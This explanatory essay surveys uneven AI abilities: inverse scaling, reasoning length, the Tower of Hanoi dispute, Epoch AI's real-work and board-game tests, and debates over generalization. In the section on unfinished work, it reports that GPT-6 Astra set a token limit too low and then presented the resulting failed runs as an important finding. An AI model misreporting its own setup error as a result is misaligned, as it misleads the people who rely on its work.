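Some tasks contain an easier task with a different answer. In a question such as "Penguins cannot (A) swim or (B) fly", a model that overlooks the "not" will choose A, because it knows that penguins swim. Sometimes the worked examples in a prompt are correct but misleading. In one of the winning tasks, the model had to judge whether somebody had been right to take a bet. In all the examples, the good bets had paid off and the bad ones had lost, which fitted the mistaken rule that a decision is good if it turns out well. The model then had to judge a sensible bet that had lost.

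The question about penguins shows how the trend could later reverse. Say a model knows a share a of the facts, guesses when it doesn't know, and takes the "not" into account with probability b when it does know. With two options, its accuracy is

(1 − a)/2 + a × b

| Model (invented numbers) | Knows the fact (a) | Applies the "not" (b) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 10% | 46% |
| Medium | 90% | 10% | 14% |
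| Large | 95% | 90% | 88% |

The medium model scores worse than the small one because it has learned more facts but still ignores the "not".

In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested the 11 tasks on PaLM, a Google model with up to 540 billion parameters. The largest version had used five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. As the models grew, accuracy fell and then recovered on six of the tasks, and kept falling on only four. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning helped further. Wei and colleagues suggest an explanation much like the one in the table, that medium-sized models can do the distracting task but only large ones can do the real one.

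The reversals are good evidence that a failure that grows with model size may not last, but they also suggest that particular skills are hard to forecast. McKenzie and colleagues also found tasks where accuracy first rose with size and then fell, and concluded that trends in smaller models are a less reliable guide to larger ones than researchers had thought. The car-wash question has the same structure as several of the winning tasks, since a model has to know that people walk short distances before that knowledge can mislead it.

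### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. Some tasks add an irrelevant probability to a simple counting question, like "You have an apple and an orange, and there is a 61% chance that the apple is a Red Delicious. How many fruits do you have?" The answer is two. Other versions add irrelevant computer code instead.

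The researchers tested the effect of reasoning length in two ways. They told the models how much to think, and they also let the models reason without a set length, collected several answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. Claude models became more likely to be distracted as they reasoned for longer. A model that reasons briefly just counts the apple and the orange, but one that reasons for longer has more room to look for a use for the 61%, and once it has written a calculation with that number, it may base its answer on it.

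OpenAI's reasoning models of the time handled the irrelevant details better but had trouble with questions that resembled a famous problem. If the wording resembled a well-known probability puzzle, they tended to apply that puzzle's method even when the question was trivial. The altered surgeon riddle also produces this kind of error.

In another task, the models predicted students' grades from their habits. Study hours were the best predictor, and with little reasoning the models relied mostly on them. With more reasoning, they gave more weight to details such as sleep and stress, which sound relevant but were poorer predictors in the data. Adding worked examples to the prompt largely corrected this, probably because the examples showed which habits mattered.

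When models choose how long to reason, confusion may cause both the longer answers and the errors. Trials in which researchers set the amount of reasoning avoid this problem, so they are better evidence that length itself can do harm. Neither kind of trial shows how common the harm is, because Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to bring it out and tested models from the first half of 2025.

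More reasoning usually helps with questions in text, as it did on Humanity's First Exam. It gives a model more chances to notice a mistake, but also more chances to reason its way into one. Which effect is larger seems to depend on whether the question contains something false that looks worth working through. When a simple question gets a long, elaborate answer, it may help to ask again with less reasoning.

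### Puzzles that need hundreds of moves

The best-known claim that reasoning models fail once problems get hard enough comes from *The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle that they could make harder in small steps. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

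Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on the easiest puzzles. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and the accuracy of both fell to zero on hard ones. As puzzles approached the difficulty at which accuracy fell to zero, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of their token allowance left. Putting the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt made little difference.

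Critics replied within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that long solutions can exceed the number of tokens a model may write, and that some models had stopped early with a note that the pattern continued. Some of the river-crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people must cross under rules about who may be left with whom, had no solution. Six or more pairs can't get across in a boat that holds three people, but Shojaee and colleagues had counted the models' failure to solve these cases as an error. Lawsen also found that models could write a short program to print the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks.

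Lawsen's paper began partly as a joke, listed a Claude model as an author and contained mistakes, as Lawsen later acknowledged. Its objection about unsolvable puzzles is still right, but its objection about length explains less than it seems to. The table shows how often a solution would be perfect if every move had the same probability of being correct, assuming about ten tokens per move.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Perfect at 99.9% per move | Perfect at 99.99% per move |
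|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 88% | 99% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 0% | 4% |

The models could write up to 64,000 tokens, which is too few for a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi solution but ample for ten disks, where they were already failing. The ten-disk solution takes 1,023 moves, and few people could write them all out without a mistake either. A small chance of error on each move could produce much of the collapse, with no change in how the model reasons.

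Length doesn't fully explain the collapse, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after about four in a river crossing puzzle that needs only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model had seen few examples of the larger river crossings in training, which fits the evidence that models do worse on less familiar versions of a problem.

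*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the tests with corrected puzzles. Models could solve river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed, but they still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks. Later that year, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues reported a perfect solution for 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering, and asked it for one move at a time. The system sampled several answers for each move, discarded any that looked malformed, and accepted a move once it led the others by enough votes.

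The experiment shows that a weak model could make the individual moves, and that long solutions failed because nothing caught its occasional mistakes. It doesn't show that the model could have planned the solution, because the prompt supplied the method. Checking has since made much longer work possible. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has used Claude to shorten the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof checker would have rejected the shortened proof if any step had been faulty.

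### High test scores and unfinished work

Most jobs have no equivalent of a proof checker, so Epoch AI tried giving models its own work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against the requirements they would set for a colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

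A model that scores 65% may save less than 65% of the work. If its draft meets 13 requirements out of 20, somebody still has to find the seven it misses, and the 13 may be the easy ones. Hong and colleagues judged that they would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of these tasks if a person had submitted it.

The errors they describe are different from miscounting coffee mugs. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. The arithmetic may well have been right, but GPT-6 Astra had not checked whether its own setup explained the result. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's house style and still produced a chart too crowded to read. Models also proposed promising research directions but had more trouble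 turning them into experiments somebody could run. In general, the models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks requiring judgment.

The next generation of models also fell short. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others in November, and none met the standard for an employee. By then, Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Fable 5.1 had scored 166.

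This is a small test at one organization, and its design makes a pass less likely. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If the researchers keep removing tasks that models have mastered, "no model passes" will remain true for a long time even as the amount of work models can do grows.

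In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026), a professor who studies entrepreneurship, describes similar weaknesses in Fable 5.2. He asked it to turn a notoriously hard literature course, taught by the poet W. H. Auden in 1941, into an enjoyable website. The first version was accurate but dull, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out. The final site had no major errors that Mollick could find, and he thought it would have taken people months to build.

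Fable 5.2 still makes simple errors and hallucinates, as its results on Humanity's First Exam and AA-Omniscience show, so Mollick's conclusion that the unevenness of AI "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" goes too far. But those mistakes have become rare enough that a skilled user can work with the model for days and mainly notice its lapses of judgment.

### Learning a board game by playing it

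A new employee who produced Fable's crowded chart would probably do better the next month. EBR-bench tests whether models can improve in this way by having them play the same board game repeatedly. The game, Earthborne Rangers, is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have learned it in training. It uses cards and requires very little spatial reasoning, so weak vision can't explain a poor result. Players explore a wilderness and can complete up to 21 objectives.

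Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models hardly learned anything from playing the game repeatedly. They played runs of 10 or 30 games, could take notes, and knew that only the last fifth of the games would count. Their scores stayed roughly flat, far below the 20 objectives that an experienced player had reached.

Much of the trouble came from fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck. When the deck is empty, the day ends. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round and gets about 15 rounds in a day, while a player who moves at random loses 3.5 and gets about five. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and got fewer than eight rounds. They kept rushing towards objectives without first dealing with whatever was causing the fatigue. They also tried few different decks, although the choice of deck can double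 a player's potential score. Even a guide to good strategy added only 2 to 3.5 objectives. Epoch AI took this as evidence that models remain fairly limited by what they have been trained on.

Within months the picture had changed. To separate learning from initial skill, the researchers now compare two conditions:

learning = best of the last two games after eight for practice − best of two games with no practice

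The gain in objectives was zero or negative at the time of an outside audit in July. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one version of the test and other leading models had gained two or three, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten games.

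The comparison with people is approximate. Thirteen people completed the study, which measured their learning as the difference between their first two games and their last two. They knew the early games wouldn't count, so they may have tried less hard in them, which would make their improvement look larger than it was, but Epoch AI found no sign of lower effort in the records of their play.

One sudden improvement came mostly from a single card rather than from learning the whole game. GPT-6 Astra discovered how to use the card to avoid most of the problems of fatigue and travel, as the best human player had. Epoch AI has since banned the card because it wanted to measure broader learning. Using it was clever play, so it would be unfair to count this against Astra, but the high scores were weak evidence of its ability to manage a deck.

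The models learn only by writing notes and reading them later. Their parameters don't change, so a model without its notes would start over. The outside auditors found that the agents' notes often contained contradictions and many irrelevant stories. Good notes might be enough for many jobs. But a person who practices also gets faster and needs the notes less, and the test doesn't measure whether models can do that.

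### Do models generalize worse than people?

Researchers who accept all these results still disagree about what they mean. In his November 2025 interview, Ilya Sutskever argued that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem fundamental. He compared a model to a student who becomes superb at competitive programming after practicing for 10,000 hours. Another student who does nearly as well after 100 hours will probably have the better career. A model trains even more than the first student, so its skill at contests is weaker evidence of how well it will do other work than the same skill in a person who had practiced little.

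In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes the related argument that a high test score doesn't show that a model understands a subject as people do. She points partly to leaked test questions and to errors that models make after small changes in wording. A system can also be right for the wrong reason. One network was very good at identifying cancerous skin lesions in photographs, partly because it had learned to look for the rulers that doctors often place beside lesions that worry them. A further difficulty is that people who design tests for humans assume the test-taker hasn't memorized a large part of the internet.

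Mitchell traces the unevenness to how models learn. People seek out information, act on the world and care about what happens, while a model in pretraining predicts text that others wrote. This explanation may be right, but it is hard to connect to any particular error. A model's failure to count steaming mugs could come from its lack of a body or from an image encoder that fails to capture the steam, and only the second explanation suggests what to measure. Some of her evidence is also out of date, such as the arithmetic problem with an irrelevant remark about small kiwis, because newer models can ignore many such remarks.

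The strongest evidence that these failures are shrinking is that models now solve problems nobody had solved. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis can't have leaked into the training data, because none existed, and if a proof passes a checker, its reasoning is valid. Models have also improved quickly at games. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out. MindStudio, a company that sells AI tools, notes that older models took that test under less favorable conditions, which makes the improvement look larger than it was. It also reports that the organization behind the test doesn't regard a near-perfect score as proof of general intelligence.

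The proofs are consistent with Sutskever's argument. Models get an enormous amount of practice in mathematics, so one would expect the student with 10,000 hours to do best there. The proofs refute the idea that models only repeat what they have read, but they don't show how well a skill carries over to a field where models get little practice.

People also get simple questions wrong, as Opper's poll about the car wash and the human score on SimpleBench show. A fair comparison has to count these mistakes, and on several tests of simple questions in text the best models now match or beat people. Mitchell's objection still applies, because it concerns which mistakes a model makes more than how many. An employer can guess from a short interview what an accountant is likely to get wrong, but success at one task is a poorer guide to the next for a model than for a person.

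If Sutskever is right, failures would disappear where developers test and train for them, but each new test in a neglected area would reveal more. Models would still need far more practice than people to learn an unfamiliar job, and making them bigger wouldn't change that without a new idea about how they learn. Mitchell's argument implies that test scores will keep overstating how well models do in real settings. If growth and reasoning are instead making models more general, they should do better on new tests, including Epoch AI's tasks, even without training on anything similar. Practice at one board game should also help them with other unfamiliar work.

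The evidence so far is mixed. When SimpleBench was new, the best model scored 42 points below people. When Humanity's First Exam was new, the best models scored higher on single attempts than the human raters did. Both benchmarks were built from questions that models had failed, so this supports the view that models are becoming more general, although the two teams chose their questions differently. Yet on Humanity's Sixth Sense, which has harder visual questions, the leading model gets only a little over half right.

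A more decisive test would be to write new simple questions every year, without first checking which ones models fail, and give them to that year's models and a group of people. If models improved as fast on these unseen questions as on the published ones, developers could not merely be patching known failures. Sutskever's explanation would look much stronger if models improved only on the published questions.
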